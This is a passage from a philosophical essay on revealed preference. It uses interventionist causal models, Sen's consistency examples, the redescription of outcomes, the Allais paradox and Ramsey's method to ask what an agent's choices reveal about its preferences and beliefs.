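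An observer who wants to know the worker's ranking has to exclude reasoning that *backtracks* from the missing offer to its likely causes and then forward again. For example, the firm offering *a* was keen on her, so it would have held back only if she had shown no interest at the interview. In that case she would have been looking for another kind of work, and would have taken *c*. But she would have made that choice with a different ranking, so it is no evidence about the one she has. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) gives a formal account of this reasoning, in which the causal laws stay the same and the background conditions change. People do think this way when they judge causes, as Halpern and Pass (2025) note in *Causality Without Causal Models*.

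### A causal model of the worker

Halpern and Pass define a *causal model* as a set of variables with an equation for each variable that the model is meant to explain. The remaining variables represent background conditions, whose values come from outside the model. If the equations contain no loops, the background conditions determine the values of all the other variables. An *intervention* that sets a variable *X* to *x* replaces the equation for *X* with *X* = *x* and leaves the other equations unchanged.

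A simple model of the worker has four variables besides the background conditions:

| Variable | Meaning | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| *M* | The jobs on offer to her | Depends on background conditions |
| *K* | The jobs she believes are on offer | *K* = *M* |
| *R* | Her ranking of the jobs | Depends on background conditions |
| *C* | The job she tries to take | The job in *K* that *R* places highest |

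In the actual case, *M* is {*a*, *b*, *c*} and *R* places *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*, so *C* = *a*. To find out what she would have chosen without the offer of *a*, we replace the equation for *M* with *M* = {*b*, *c*}. Now *K* is {*b*, *c*}, *R* is unchanged, and *C* = *b*. A behaviourist about preference can leave out *R*, build the ranking into the equation for *C*, and get the same answer.

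Pearl's interventions are replacements of this kind, and he doesn't need to specify how anyone would carry them out. Woodward puts conditions on how the change is made, because some ways of making it can mislead. Low air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings storms. If we changed the reading by changing the pressure, the storms would change too, even though barometers don't cause storms.

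Woodward's *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective* bases two definitions on this idea. *X* is a *total cause* of *Y* if some possible intervention on *X* alone would change *Y*, for some values of the other variables. *X* is a *direct cause* of *Y*, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y* or its probability distribution while separate interventions hold all the other variables in the set fixed. The worker's menu is a total cause of her choice but not a direct one, because she still takes *b* if we fix her belief at {*b*, *c*} and put *a* back on the menu.

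A direct cause may also fail to be a total cause. In Woodward's example, contraceptive pills directly raise the risk of thrombosis but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which raises the risk too. If the two effects cancel exactly, changing only whether someone takes the pill doesn't change the risk. Similarly, a higher salary might attract the worker to *b* and also make her suspect that *b* is dangerous. An observer who raised the salary and saw no change in her choice would be wrong to conclude that she didn't care about money.

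The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock's four conditions for *I* to be an intervention on *X* with respect to *Y*. For the worker, *X* is the menu and *Y* is her choice.

1. *I* must be the only cause of *X*. Normally a worker's menu depends partly on her tastes, because she applies for jobs she likes. Someone who assigns offers to her at random breaks that connection.
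2. *I* must not cause *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*. A drug trial without a placebo fails this condition if being given a pill makes patients feel better whatever is in it.
3. *I* must not itself have a cause that affects *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*. A recession that makes one firm cancel its offer may also make the worker more cautious.
4. *I* must leave the other causes of *Y* as they were, apart from those on the path from *I* through *X* to *Y*. If the worker faces one menu in spring and another a year later, her rent may have risen in between.

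None of these conditions refers to people, so a storm that destroys a letter can be an intervention, and an experimenter's deliberate act is not one unless it meets the conditions.

An intervention need not be physically possible either. Any real process that moved the moon might also disturb the tides in some other way, but Woodward argues that we can use Newtonian theory to work out what would happen if only the moon's pull changed, and that this is enough. Incoherent interventions are harder to handle. Suppose we describe an option as "*b*, after turning down *a*" and ask what the worker would choose from a menu that has this option but lacks *a*. No such menu could exist, so on the standard nearest-world theory, any claim about what she would choose from it is automatically true. Baumgartner, in *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, finds two answers in Woodward's work. By the definition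 in Woodward's 2003 book, a causal claim is false if the intervention it requires is impossible, but a 2008 paper by Woodward treats such claims as having no clear sense. The later answer seems better here, because the problem comes from how we described the option, not from anything about the worker.

### Where the accounts disagree

Lewis's small miracle and Woodward's intervention both change one thing without changing its past, but the accounts still give some sentences different truth values. One example is "If she had had at least two offers, she would have taken *a*," when she did have at least two offers and took *a*. Stalnaker and Lewis both treat the actual world as the single nearest world to itself, so for them the sentence is true. On the interventionist reading, it is true only if she would take *a* however we gave her at least two offers, so it is false, because we could offer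 her {*b*, *c*}, which doesn't include *a*.

The interventionist reading has trouble with a different sentence, "If she had taken *b* or *c*, she would have taken *b*." This is a natural way to say that *b* is her second choice. But if the result must hold however we make the "if" clause true, then the sentence implies that if she had taken *c*, she would have taken *b*, which is absurd. Thomas McKay and Peter van Inwagen made the same point in 1977 with the claim that if Spain had entered the Second World War on either side, it would have joined the Axis. Some philosophers answer that the claim about Spain just means that Spain would never have fought for the Allies.

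Conditionals inside other conditionals cause more trouble. Briggs (2012), in *Interventionist counterfactuals*, shows that a natural extension of the causal-model account to such sentences invalidates *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer *q* from *p* and "if *p*, then *q*". Suppose the worker has offers of *b* and *c* only, and takes *b*. Consider the sentence "If she took *b*, then if she had also had an offer of *a*, she would have taken *b*." To evaluate it, we first replace the equation for *C* with *C* = *b*. Changing the menu then makes no difference to her choice, so the sentence is true. Since she did take *b*, it follows by *modus ponens* that she would have taken *b* if she had also had an offer of *a*. But in the original model she would have taken *a*.

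In response, *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds* explores giving up the idea of nearness. Fisher (2017), in *Causal counterfactuals are not interventionist counterfactuals*, instead argues that a strictly interventionist account is too limited and offers a different answer to Briggs.

Counterfactuals can also be analysed by the nearness of possible worlds, without interventions. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) represents a world by a list of facts and a list of causal rules, and compares worlds on both. In its example, one key on a keyboard makes a video-game character jump, and nobody is pressing it. If someone pressed it, the character *might* jump, because two kinds of world are possible and neither is nearer. A world where the rule holds and the character jumps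 keeps more of the actual rules, while a world where the rule fails and the character stays put keeps more of the actual facts. We can say that the character *would* jump only if we add that the rule still holds. Claims about what the worker would choose similarly depend on assuming that her way of choosing stays the same when her menu changes.

Few of these disputes affect a choice function, because each entry specifies one menu exactly and contains no further conditional. The practical advantage of the interventionist account is that an observer can use it to identify which experiment would test an entry.

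### Three experiments

In the most direct experiment, the observer changes the menu by persuading the firm offering *a* not to send its letter, and the worker then chooses from {*b*, *c*}.

The observer could instead change only what she believes about the menu. The firm sends the letter, but the observer intercepts it. *M* is still {*a*, *b*, *c*}, *K* becomes {*b*, *c*}, and the model again predicts that she will take *b*. The two experiments give different results if she doesn't know what is on offer. Suppose the letter about *a* always goes to her junk folder. Adding *a* to the menu then makes no difference, and an observer who changed only the menu might conclude that she prefers *b* to *a*. The observer would discover the mistake by telling her about the offer.

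The third experiment forces the choice. Someone accepts *c* in her name, and she can't get out of it. In the model, this replaces the equation for *C* with *C* = *c*. If her ranking is fixed and her beliefs are correct, her choice function is the original equation for *C*, written out for every menu. Changing *M* or *K* gives that equation a new input and shows the output. Forcing the choice removes the equation, so the result would be *c* whatever was on offer and whatever she thought of it.

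Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that she prefers *b* to *c* and that she prefers *c* to *b*. If she freely takes *c* from {*b*, *c*}, the observer can be certain that she prefers *c*, assuming the model is right. If someone else makes her take *c*, the probability is still one half. Pearl marks the difference with a "do" operator:

$$P(c \succ b \mid C=c)=1, \qquad P(c \succ b \mid do(C=c))=\tfrac12.$$

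The forced choice can still show what follows from taking *c*, such as whether she enjoys the work, but not whether she would have chosen the job.

Bribing the agent to choose *c* is more informative than forcing her to, because her beliefs and ranking still affect what she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls changes like this, which add a new influence without removing the old ones, "soft" interventions. If she stays with *b* when the observer adds £500 to the pay for *c* but switches at £1,000, the observer learns roughly how much more she values *b*. The bribe works because it also changes her menu, which now contains *c* with £1,000 attached.

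### When removing an option is news

Suppose *a* and *b* are jobs in the same industry, which the worker thinks is 90 per cent likely to be sound. Job *a* is worth 12 to her and *b* is worth 10 if the industry is sound, and both are worth nothing if it isn't. Job *c*, in another industry, is worth 7 either way. The expected utilities are 10.8, 9 and 7, so she takes *a* from the full menu and ranks *b* second.

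Now the firm offering *a* withdraws. If its letter blames a collapse in the industry, the withdrawal fails Woodward's second condition, since the letter changes her opinion of *b* as well as her menu. Leaving out the explanation may not help. Say she thinks a firm has a one in ten chance of withdrawing an offer if the industry is sound, and nine in ten if it isn't. After the withdrawal, her credence that the industry is sound is

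$$\frac{0.9\times0.1}{0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9}=0.5.$$

Job *b* is now worth only 5 to her, so she takes *c*. An observer who treated this as a choice between *b* and *c* as she originally saw them would get her ranking backwards.

In this second case the news reaches her through the menu, so the withdrawal can satisfy all four conditions as an intervention on the menu. But it isn't an intervention on availability alone, because it also changes what she thinks of the remaining jobs. Halpern and Pass describe a similar problem in lending, where an applicant's gender may affect a loan decision both through salary and through prejudice about who repays. To isolate the effect through salary, they hold the lender's view of the applicant's reliability at its actual value. Here the observer has to hold the worker's credence at 0.9 while taking away *a*. The observer could do this by tossing a coin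 to decide whether she keeps the offer, and telling her so. She then learns nothing about the industry and takes *b*. Tossing the coin in secret wouldn't work, because she would still read the withdrawal as bad news.

"If *a* had not been available" is therefore ambiguous. The worker would have taken *c* after an ordinary withdrawal and *b* after a coin toss that she knew about. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* proposes that an intervention is well defined only if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention can reliably identify that effect. "Remove *a*" doesn't meet this standard until we specify how *a* is removed and what the worker will know about the removal. Menus that carry information also create problems for the consistency axioms.

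### Choices that change when someone tests them

A worker's tastes may change between one menu and the next, and the first choice may change them. Someone who has just eaten a burrito may want sushi, even if they would have chosen another burrito that morning.

Randomly assigning menus to different people avoids this problem, but shows only how the group behaves on average. Suppose a third of workers rank the jobs *a*, *b*, *c*, a third rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, and a third rank them *c*, *a*, *b*. In a large enough experiment, about two-thirds will choose *a* over *b*, two-thirds *b* over *c*, and two-thirds *c* over *a*. The averages form a cycle, although every worker has a consistent ranking.

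Experimental economists often ask one person to choose from many menus in a single sitting, then draw one menu at random and carry out the choice made from it. The person's tastes have little time to change, and any of the choices might be the one carried out. If the person satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, the best strategy is to treat each menu as if it were the only one, because improving the choice from any menu improves the whole lottery. People who violate the axiom may let their answer to one menu depend on the others.

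Other dispositions are what philosophers call *finkish*, meaning that the conditions for displaying them also destroy them. Groucho Marx joked that he didn't want to belong to any club that would have him as a member. Someone who really felt this way might prefer club *a* to club *b* until *a* offered him a place. Offered both, he would join *b*. "He would choose *a* from {*a*, *b*}" is false, even though he preferred *a* before the offer, because the offer changes *R* in the causal model.

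A *masked* disposition is still present during the test, but something stops it from showing. A cashier who would pocket money left on the counter may leave it there when a supervisor is watching. The supervisor's presence affects her choice without changing what she wants or what is on the counter, so an open test fails Woodward's second condition. The claim is about what she would do if the money were there and she believed nobody was watching, which a hidden camera might settle.

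The claim could be true even if no such test were possible. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has accused interventionists of tying the concept of cause to one kind of test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that causal claims depend on what would happen under an intervention, whether or not anyone can carry it out, and that ordinary observation can also be evidence for them.

The easiest method is to ask the worker which job she would take, but this doesn't test her choice function, because it doesn't make her believe that she has those offers. Her answer can reflect a wish to sound ambitious or a poor understanding of herself, and she loses nothing if it is wrong. Economists call the gap between such answers and real choices *hypothetical bias*. In studies of willingness to pay, people commonly name a higher price than they pay when the money is real.

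### Is the account circular?

Woodward defines causes in terms of interventions, and an intervention is itself a kind of cause. He accepts that this rules out reducing causation to anything non-causal, but denies that it makes the definition useless. To test whether *X* causes *Y*, we need to know how the intervention affects *X* and whether it can affect *Y* other than through *X*, but we don't need to know already whether *X* causes *Y*. In the worker's case, we need to know that the coin controls her offer and can affect her choice only through that offer, but not what she will choose.

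This reply is somewhat weaker for agents than for barometers. To be sure that a removal gives the worker no new information, an observer needs to know something about her beliefs, and those may be part of what the observer hoped to infer.

Gijsbers and de Bruin (2013) follow the objection further in *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*. Knowing that the coin controls the offer is also causal knowledge, so by Woodward's definition it involves a claim about another intervention, and so on without end. The philosophers Clark Glymour and Henk de Regt conclude that the definition can't give the meaning of causal claims. Gijsbers and de Bruin disagree. They compare the definition to defining a law as a rule made by the legislature, and the legislature as the body that the laws authorise to make them. These definitions can't help anyone find the first law, but they may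 still capture what a law is. They take Baumgartner's objection more seriously. Baumgartner asks how anyone could have acquired causal knowledge in the first place. Woodward answers that every method of causal inference needs some causal assumptions to begin with.

Agency theorists instead explain causation in terms of action. In 1993 Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that *A* causes *B* if bringing about *A* would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about *B*. They argued that we learn what "bringing about" means by doing things, much as we learn what "red" means by seeing red things, so we don't need a concept of cause first.

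But a free action may be a bad experiment. If someone looks up the air pressure and freely sets a barometer to match, its reading will still correlate with storms. Another problem is that nobody can move continental plates. Menzies and Price answered that we can call the plates' movement a cause of earthquakes because it resembles processes that seismologists can control in simulations. But a simulation is a good guide only if it involves the same causes, so their answer relies on the concept of causation, which they were trying to explain.

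Gijsbers and de Bruin therefore use agency only to explain how causal knowledge could begin, and leave Woodward's definition unchanged. Children first learn what they can bring about by acting, and later extend the idea to causes that nobody controls, where Woodward's conditions become useful. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Price (2014) now prefers to give up the search for a definition and explain why creatures that act came to talk about causes. This explanation can use causal language without being circular, provided the creatures didn't need that language to get started.

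Woodward also thinks it plausible that people treat their own voluntary actions as interventions by default. If so, a worker deciding between *b* and *c* thinks about her choice much as the observer thinks about the forced one, setting it to *b* or to *c* and asking what would follow. The observer who wants to know her ranking instead asks what leads her to make the choice.

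## How should an agent's options be described?

When the firm offering job *a* withdrew, an observer who assumed that *b* was still the same option could misread the worker's choice of *c*. The consistency axioms all require assuming that an option stays the same from one menu to another, because they compare what an agent does with it on each. Hudík complains in *When x Becomes x′* that choice theorists have no systematic account of when an option stays the same, and rely on intuition and skill at modelling.

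### The last apple and the invitation to tea

Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. Two of his examples have become standard.

At dinner, a fruit basket reaches a guest with one apple left in it. She would like the apple, but she thinks it rude to take the last one, so she has no fruit. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one:

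$$C(\{\text{no fruit, apple 1}\})=\{\text{no fruit}\},$$
$$C(\{\text{no fruit, apple 1, apple 2}\})=\{\text{apple 1}\}.$$

Her choices violate property alpha, which requires a chosen option to stay chosen when other options are removed. They also violate the weak axiom, because she chooses apple 1 when she could take no fruit, and then rejects apple 1 in favor of taking no fruit.

In the other example, an acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she prefers going to staying at home. If the acquaintance had offered her a choice of tea or cocaine, she would have stayed at home:

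$$C(\{\text{tea, home}\})=\{\text{tea}\},$$
$$C(\{\text{tea, home, cocaine}\})=\{\text{home}\}.$$

Alpha fails again because she chooses home from the larger menu but rejects it from the smaller one. Neither agent violates beta, which applies only when an agent would accept two options from the same menu.

The extra option matters for different reasons in the two cases. The guest learns nothing about the first apple from the second, but she can now take one and still leave one for somebody else. The other woman learns something about her host from the offer of cocaine. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, distinguish a menu that shows what a rule of conduct requires from a menu that supplies missing information. An observer could test the second explanation by having a friend tell the woman about the cocaine before she receives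 an ordinary invitation to tea. If the explanation is right, she will stay at home even though nobody has offered her any.

### Repairing the axiom

The guest's choices become consistent if we treat "the last apple" and "an apple, with another left" as different options. She prefers an apple with another left to no fruit, and no fruit to the last apple. Her two menus now have only one option in common, so her choices from them can't violate alpha or the weak axiom.

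Some menus then become impossible. No single basket could offer her both "the last apple" and "an apple, with another left", so an observer can't use the theorem that builds a ranking from all pairs and triples. The observer can still use Richter's chains of choices. She chose "an apple, with another left" over no fruit, and no fruit over "the last apple", and these two choices determine the whole ranking.

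Baccelli and Mongin object that repairs like this save alpha only trivially, because alpha no longer applies to the two menus. They would prefer a redescription under which alpha requires the puzzling choice.

One of the redescriptions they discuss seems to do this. In their version of the dinner, the guest takes the medium slice of cake from a plate of three, but the small slice when the plate holds only small and medium. We can relabel the slices by rank, so that she takes the second-largest both times. Baccelli and Mongin count this as another trivial repair, but the menu {second-largest, largest} is part of the menu {smallest, second-largest, largest}. Since she takes the second-largest slice from the bigger menu, alpha requires her to take it from the smaller one, and she does. (This works only if we don't also label the smaller of two slices "smallest".)

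For the tea case, they describe a repair by the economist Walter Bossert. The woman doesn't know what kind of house she is visiting, so the invitation is really a gamble between tea in a house without cocaine and tea in a house with it. Bossert represents the gamble as a set of possible outcomes. If we add probabilities, we can use the expected utility formula. Suppose tea is worth 10 to her in the first kind of house and −20 in the second, staying at home is worth 0, and her credence that the host keeps cocaine is 0.05. Going is then worth

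$$0.95\times10+0.05\times(-20)=8.5,$$

so she goes. The offer of cocaine raises her credence to 1 and lowers the value of tea to −20, so she stays at home.

Baccelli and Mongin point out that alpha again doesn't constrain her choice, since the original gamble isn't on the second menu. That seems a small defect, because the model makes many other predictions. It implies that she will refuse tea after the friend's warning, and will refuse any host she thinks is more than one-third likely to keep cocaine.

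### Nothing, with regret

Redescription is also a common response to a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Someone chooses between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of 100 million and a 10 per cent chance of 500 million. Allais thought it reasonable to take the certain 100 million in the first case and the chance of 500 million in the second. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this combination if the outcomes are sums of money. In both cases, the option with the smaller prize is better exactly when

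$$0.11\,u(100)>0.10\,u(500)+0.01\,u(0).$$

The usual repair treats "nothing, with regret" as a different outcome from "nothing", because someone who gambles in the first case and wins nothing also regrets giving up a certain fortune. Suppose the utilities of 0, 100 million and 500 million francs are 0, 1 and 1.2. Allais's choices then fit expected utility if "nothing, with regret" has a utility below −1, so the regret has to lower utility by more than the difference between 100 million francs and nothing.

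Baccelli and Mongin think this repair leaves out some regrets. Suppose a draw from 100 numbered balls settles the gamble, and balls 1 to 10 pay 500 million. Anyone prone to regret would also regret taking the certain 100 million if one of those balls came up. If we include all such regrets and compare the options ball by ball, the comparisons are the same in both of Allais's cases, so the agent should take the smaller prize both times or neither time. Disappointment can explain the choices Allais described because it depends on the gamble's own average. Winning nothing falls 139 million short of that average in the first case and only 50 million short in the second. But a theory of disappointment still violates the usual axiom when the outcomes are sums of money.

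An observer may not care whether the axiom survives. It is more useful to the observer that a full theory of regret can be wrong about the agent's choices, whereas someone who adds the word "regret" only where it is needed can fit almost any choices.

### A utility function that fits anything

Suppose a worker takes *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*. If we count "*a* when the alternative is *b*" and "*a* when the alternative is *c*" as different options, her choices no longer form a cycle. We can make any behaviour consistent by continuing to split options this way.

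Let *h* be a history, meaning everything the agent has observed and done up to some choice, including the menu it now faces. A *policy* π assigns an act to each history. Define

$$u(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(h),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In every history, the agent takes the only act with a utility of 1, so it maximises *u*. To cover a whole life, we can assign 1 to a complete history in which the agent follows π at every step and 0 to any other. Following π then guarantees a utility of 1 however the world responds, so it maximises expected utility whatever the agent's credences are. If the agent sometimes chooses at random, we can assign 1 to every act it might take. The agent is then indifferent between those acts, but we can't infer from these utilities how often it takes each one.

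If an agent's options can be described in whatever way fits its choices, then Mr Jones, who paid three premiums to end up with the property he started with, counts as having done exactly what he wanted. Even a stone counts as maximising utility, because we can assign it a preference for lying still.

This proves that for every policy there is a utility function over histories and acts that the policy maximises. So saying that an agent maximises expected utility rules out no behaviour if we can describe outcomes as finely as we like. The philosopher Schwarz accepts this in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*. He argues that for any behaviour, we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way, and the behaviour would be a good means to that goal. He is interested in a general theory of how to act on given goals and information, and he doesn't expect such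 a theory to predict what people buy.

The construction doesn't affect the theorems about rankings, because they concern options that appear on more than one menu. If the options are just three jobs, most of the possible choice functions fit no ranking unless we label each job with the menu it came from.

It also doesn't show that all attributions of goals are equally good. Given four fixed options, an agent that chose at random from every possible menu of them would almost never fit a ranking, so it is still striking when an agent does fit one, even though the trivial function fits too. We also have no reason to think that the agent has the trivial goal, since we obtained the function by copying out the agent's policy.

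For the same reason, the trivial function predicts nothing. To know its value in a new history, we must already know what the agent would do there. An observer who has seen the choices from every menu but one still can't use the function to predict the last choice. In *Objects of revealed preference*, Schwarz imagines a choice between an apple and a banana on a Monday afternoon in Paris. If the day, the place and the alternative are all part of the option, that option will never appear on another menu, so the method of inferring utilities from choices fails.

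### Where to stop

Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1970 that a description of an option must include everything that matters to the agent, and *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* repeats this rule. But an observer trying to find out what matters to the agent doesn't have that information at the start. Fumagalli's *On the Individuation of Choice Options* (2020) reviews worries about redescribing options, including that it makes decision theory trivial and impossible to falsify. Philosophers have proposed several limits on redescription.

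John Broome's rule is to treat two outcomes as distinct when some difference between them would justify a rational agent in preferring one, and as the same outcome otherwise. The guest has a reason to distinguish taking the last apple from taking one of two, because taking the last one is bad manners. The worker with cyclic choices has no evident reason to care whether *a* was offered with *b* or with *c*, so her cycle remains a violation.

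James Dreier objects that a good reason for a choice may not be the agent's reason. Suppose the guest leaves the last apple only because she is confused. Broome's rule would let an observer call her polite and miss a real inconsistency. Schwarz worries about the opposite case, a preference that no good reason supports. Imagine a worker who will pay to sign her contract on an even-numbered date. If rationality requires her to be indifferent between dates, Broome's rule forces us to give them the same utility. Paying for an even date then looks like a failure to pursue her goals, when she is in fact pursuing a silly goal quite efficiently. Since agents can have silly goals, this is a serious problem for anyone using Broome's rule to infer what an agent's goals are.

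Dreier's alternative, as Lara Buchak formulates it, is to distinguish two outcomes if and only if the agent prefers one to the other. Similarly, according to Beck, Fumagalli would add a factor to the description only if we can show that the agent's preferences track it. Both proposals handle the confused guest and the worker with a favourite date correctly, but they seem circular as methods of inference, because describing the options requires already knowing the preferences we are trying to infer.

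Other evidence can remove the circularity. Dreier suggests asking the agent, which should work for apples. Baccelli and Mongin doubt it would work for Allais's gambles, where the agent may not understand the distinction the theorist has in mind. If an agent says she would have regretted gambling, we still don't know which outcomes to relabel, or even whether regret belongs in the outcomes at all.

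### Coffee, tea and Thoma's test

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, tries to describe options using the agent's beliefs without mentioning motives. Beck sets out her two conditions:

1. The description must be consistent with what the agent believes about her actions and their consequences, provided those beliefs are consistent with one another.
2. The description must include any feature she perceives that affects her choices, meaning that in some situation she would choose differently if she believed the feature was present than if she believed it was absent.

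The second condition applies to an example from *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma, 2021). On the first day, a woman drinks coffee because she prefers the taste. On the second day, she drinks tea to steady her nerves for an important meeting. If the options are just "coffee" and "tea", her choices conflict. But she would have drunk coffee on the second day if she had believed there was no meeting, so the meeting belongs in the description. The options become "coffee before an important meeting", "coffee on an ordinary day" and so on, and the conflict disappears. Thoma uses the example in a wider defence of behaviourism about preference.

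Testing the second condition requires an intervention on belief, like intercepting the worker's letter.

Schwarz finds the first condition too weak. Someone knows that one cup holds water and the other petrol, but mixes them up and picks up the petrol. Both "taking the water" and "taking the petrol" seem consistent with her beliefs about what she can do, yet she doesn't prefer petrol. All-or-nothing belief is also too crude for someone who suspects that an apple is made of wax. We could instead describe her option as "taking the thing that looks like an apple", which gives her fruit in some states of the world and wax in others.

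Even that may not be enough. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, argues that an option should contain no information the agent is unsure of, but enough to distinguish it from every other available act, and that these demands often conflict. If she thinks there is some chance that her arms have just become paralysed, she can't be sure that she can take the thing that looks like an apple.

The second condition, by contrast, seems to admit too much. The worker perceives whether *c* is on the menu, and this can affect whether she takes *a* or *b*. If an observer therefore includes it in the description of every job, no job appears on two menus and every choice function fits a ranking again. Thoma (2023), in *Reply to Hausman*, suggests that we choose the level of description only to capture the agent's choices in the context that interests us. We can then often ignore features that don't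 matter for that purpose.

Beck objects that Thoma hasn't explained why a feature that changes the agent's choice belongs in the description when other features the agent believes the option has do not. The obvious explanation is that the agent's motives respond to that feature. The meeting, for example, matters because the agent wants to be calm. If so, Beck argues, Thoma's test requires the same information as Fumagalli's, and Thoma has only avoided the words "preference" and "motive".

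Beck is probably right about why most such features matter, but an observer can apply the test without knowing the explanation. The observer can tell the woman that her meeting is cancelled and see whether she goes back to coffee. If she does, the meeting belongs in the description, whether she wanted to be calm, was following her doctor's advice or always drinks what her boss drinks. The observer needs to know something about her beliefs, but not which of these motives she has.

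The two tests can also give different answers. Suppose meetings make her so absent-minded that she picks up the nearest cup, which happens to contain tea. Thoma's test includes the meeting in the description of her options because it changes her choice, so the observer concludes that she prefers tea on meeting days. Fumagalli's test leaves the meeting out because it doesn't change what she wants. Thoma's description is better for predicting which cup she will pick up, but worse for finding out what she would like to drink, because she picked up the tea by mistake.

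### What makes an attribution informative

Economists usually avoid trivial utility functions by deciding in advance what people can care about. In consumer theory, the options are bundles of goods, so a bundle on Monday is the same option as that bundle on Tuesday. This is why a person's choices can violate GARP. The shopper who twice passed over the cheaper of two bundles fails the test, but would pass if each bundle counted as a different option on each occasion. Schwarz notes that, because of this restriction, economists' utility functions often misrepresent people who care about more than goods.

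An observer can allow for such people and still restrict the utility function. Schwarz suggests that, if prediction were the aim, he would keep the expected utility rule and limit what utilities can depend on. For the dinner guest, suppose that taking an apple has utility *t*, minus a penalty *m* if it is the last one, where *m* is zero or positive, and that taking no fruit has utility 0. For baskets of one to ten apples, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of taking and declining, and the trivial function can fit them all. Ignoring ties, the function with *t* and *m* fits only three: she never takes an apple, she always does, or she does unless it is the last. If she declines the only apple but takes one of two, she fits only the third pattern, which predicts that she will take an apple from each of the other eight baskets.

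A simple function that fits all the data may still be wrong about new cases. In Beck's version of the coffee example, an observer sees the woman only on days without important meetings and gives coffee a higher utility than tea on every day. This summarizes her choices so far perfectly, but it is false as a claim about how she decides, because it leaves out the process that will make her choose tea when she has an important meeting. More observations on ordinary days wouldn't reveal the error.

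Redescribing the options after a surprise is therefore reasonable if the observer then tests the new description on other menus. An observer who has decided that the guest won't take the last apple can watch whether she takes the last pear. If she does, perhaps she thinks nobody else likes pears. The observer can add that to the description too, but would need another dinner to test it.

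## Can choices separate what an agent wants from what it believes?

Sam ate a spoonful of wasabi because she thought it was avocado cream. She would have made the same choice if she had loved wasabi and known what it was. An observer who knows either her beliefs or her tastes can learn the other from her choice, but one who knows neither can't tell these two cases apart.

### The argument from belief

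Philosophers of economics use cases like Sam's to argue against behaviourism about preference. Beck credits the argument to Alexander Rosenberg and Daniel Hausman. Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so knowing an agent's choices isn't enough to know her preferences, as it would be if preferences were nothing but choices. A vegetarian who thinks the falafel contains meat will order something else, although her tastes haven't changed. Beck adds that many economic models have a credence function separate from the utility function, and the utility function alone doesn't determine what the agent in the model will do.

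A behaviourist can reply that beliefs are part of the circumstances of a choice. "She prefers falafel to kebab" would then mean that she would choose falafel in circumstances that include her believing it is vegetarian. Francesco Guala objects that this brings back the kind of psychological concept that behaviourists wanted to eliminate. In one of his examples, Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. If we count only the options each man thought he had, Vincent chose between two restaurants and Tony had only one, so Tony's dinner reveals no preference between them. That description seems right, but it depends on Tony's belief, which we couldn't learn just by watching the two men walk in.

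### Outcomes that nobody can choose

In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) argues that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference, and says its problems are especially clear in game theory. A game theorist needs each player's utility for every outcome, but the outcome depends on what several players do. Suppose Ann can end a game at once or pass the turn to Bob, who then picks *x* or *y*. Whether she should pass depends on how much she likes *x* and *y*, and on which she expects Bob to pick. She never chooses between *x* and *y* herself, so if she passes, she may be hoping for either.

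*The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen 2011) discusses the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which Adam and Eve each play Dove or Hawk. Adam's utility is 3 if both play Dove, 2 if both play Hawk, 4 if only he plays Hawk and 1 if only he plays Dove. Eve's utilities mirror his. The game theorist Ken Binmore holds that such numbers just summarise choices. On his view, when Eve plays Dove, Adam's utility is 4 for Hawk and 3 for Dove because he would play Hawk if he knew she had played Dove. When Eve plays Hawk, his utility is 2 for Hawk and 1 for Dove because he would play Hawk if he knew she had played Hawk. Lehtinen replies that Adam doesn't know Eve's move in the actual game, so these are choices in two other decision problems.

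Even those two choices don't show whether Adam would rather both played Dove or both played Hawk, and the game is a dilemma only if he would rather both played Dove. If his utility when both play Hawk were 3.5 instead of 2, he would make the same two choices, but he would rather both played Hawk.

An observer could offer Adam a direct choice among the outcomes, but some outcomes change when he chooses them. If he picks "both play Dove" from a menu, Eve hasn't decided to trust him. Similarly, someone who badly wants a surprise party can't order one for herself. Hausman therefore seems right that people have some preferences that none of their choices could reveal directly. An observer has to ask about these preferences or infer them from other choices.

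### Ramsey's gambles

An observer could investigate Tony's beliefs by offering him bets on whether Pizza Vesuvio is open, but his choice of bet also depends on how much he wants the prizes. In 1926 Frank Ramsey showed how to measure an agent's credences and utilities together, without knowing either in advance, if the agent maximises expected utility.

The traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam revealed her utility for Bangkok through a lottery whose chances she had been told. Ramsey's method doesn't require anyone to tell her the chances.

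1. *Find an even chance.* We need an event that she doesn't care about for its own sake, which Ramsey called "ethically neutral". A coin landing heads will probably do. We offer her Cardiff on heads and Amsterdam on tails, or the reverse. If she is indifferent, her credence *P* in heads satisfies
$$P\,u(\text{Cardiff})+(1-P)\,u(\text{Amsterdam})=P\,u(\text{Amsterdam})+(1-P)\,u(\text{Cardiff}).$$
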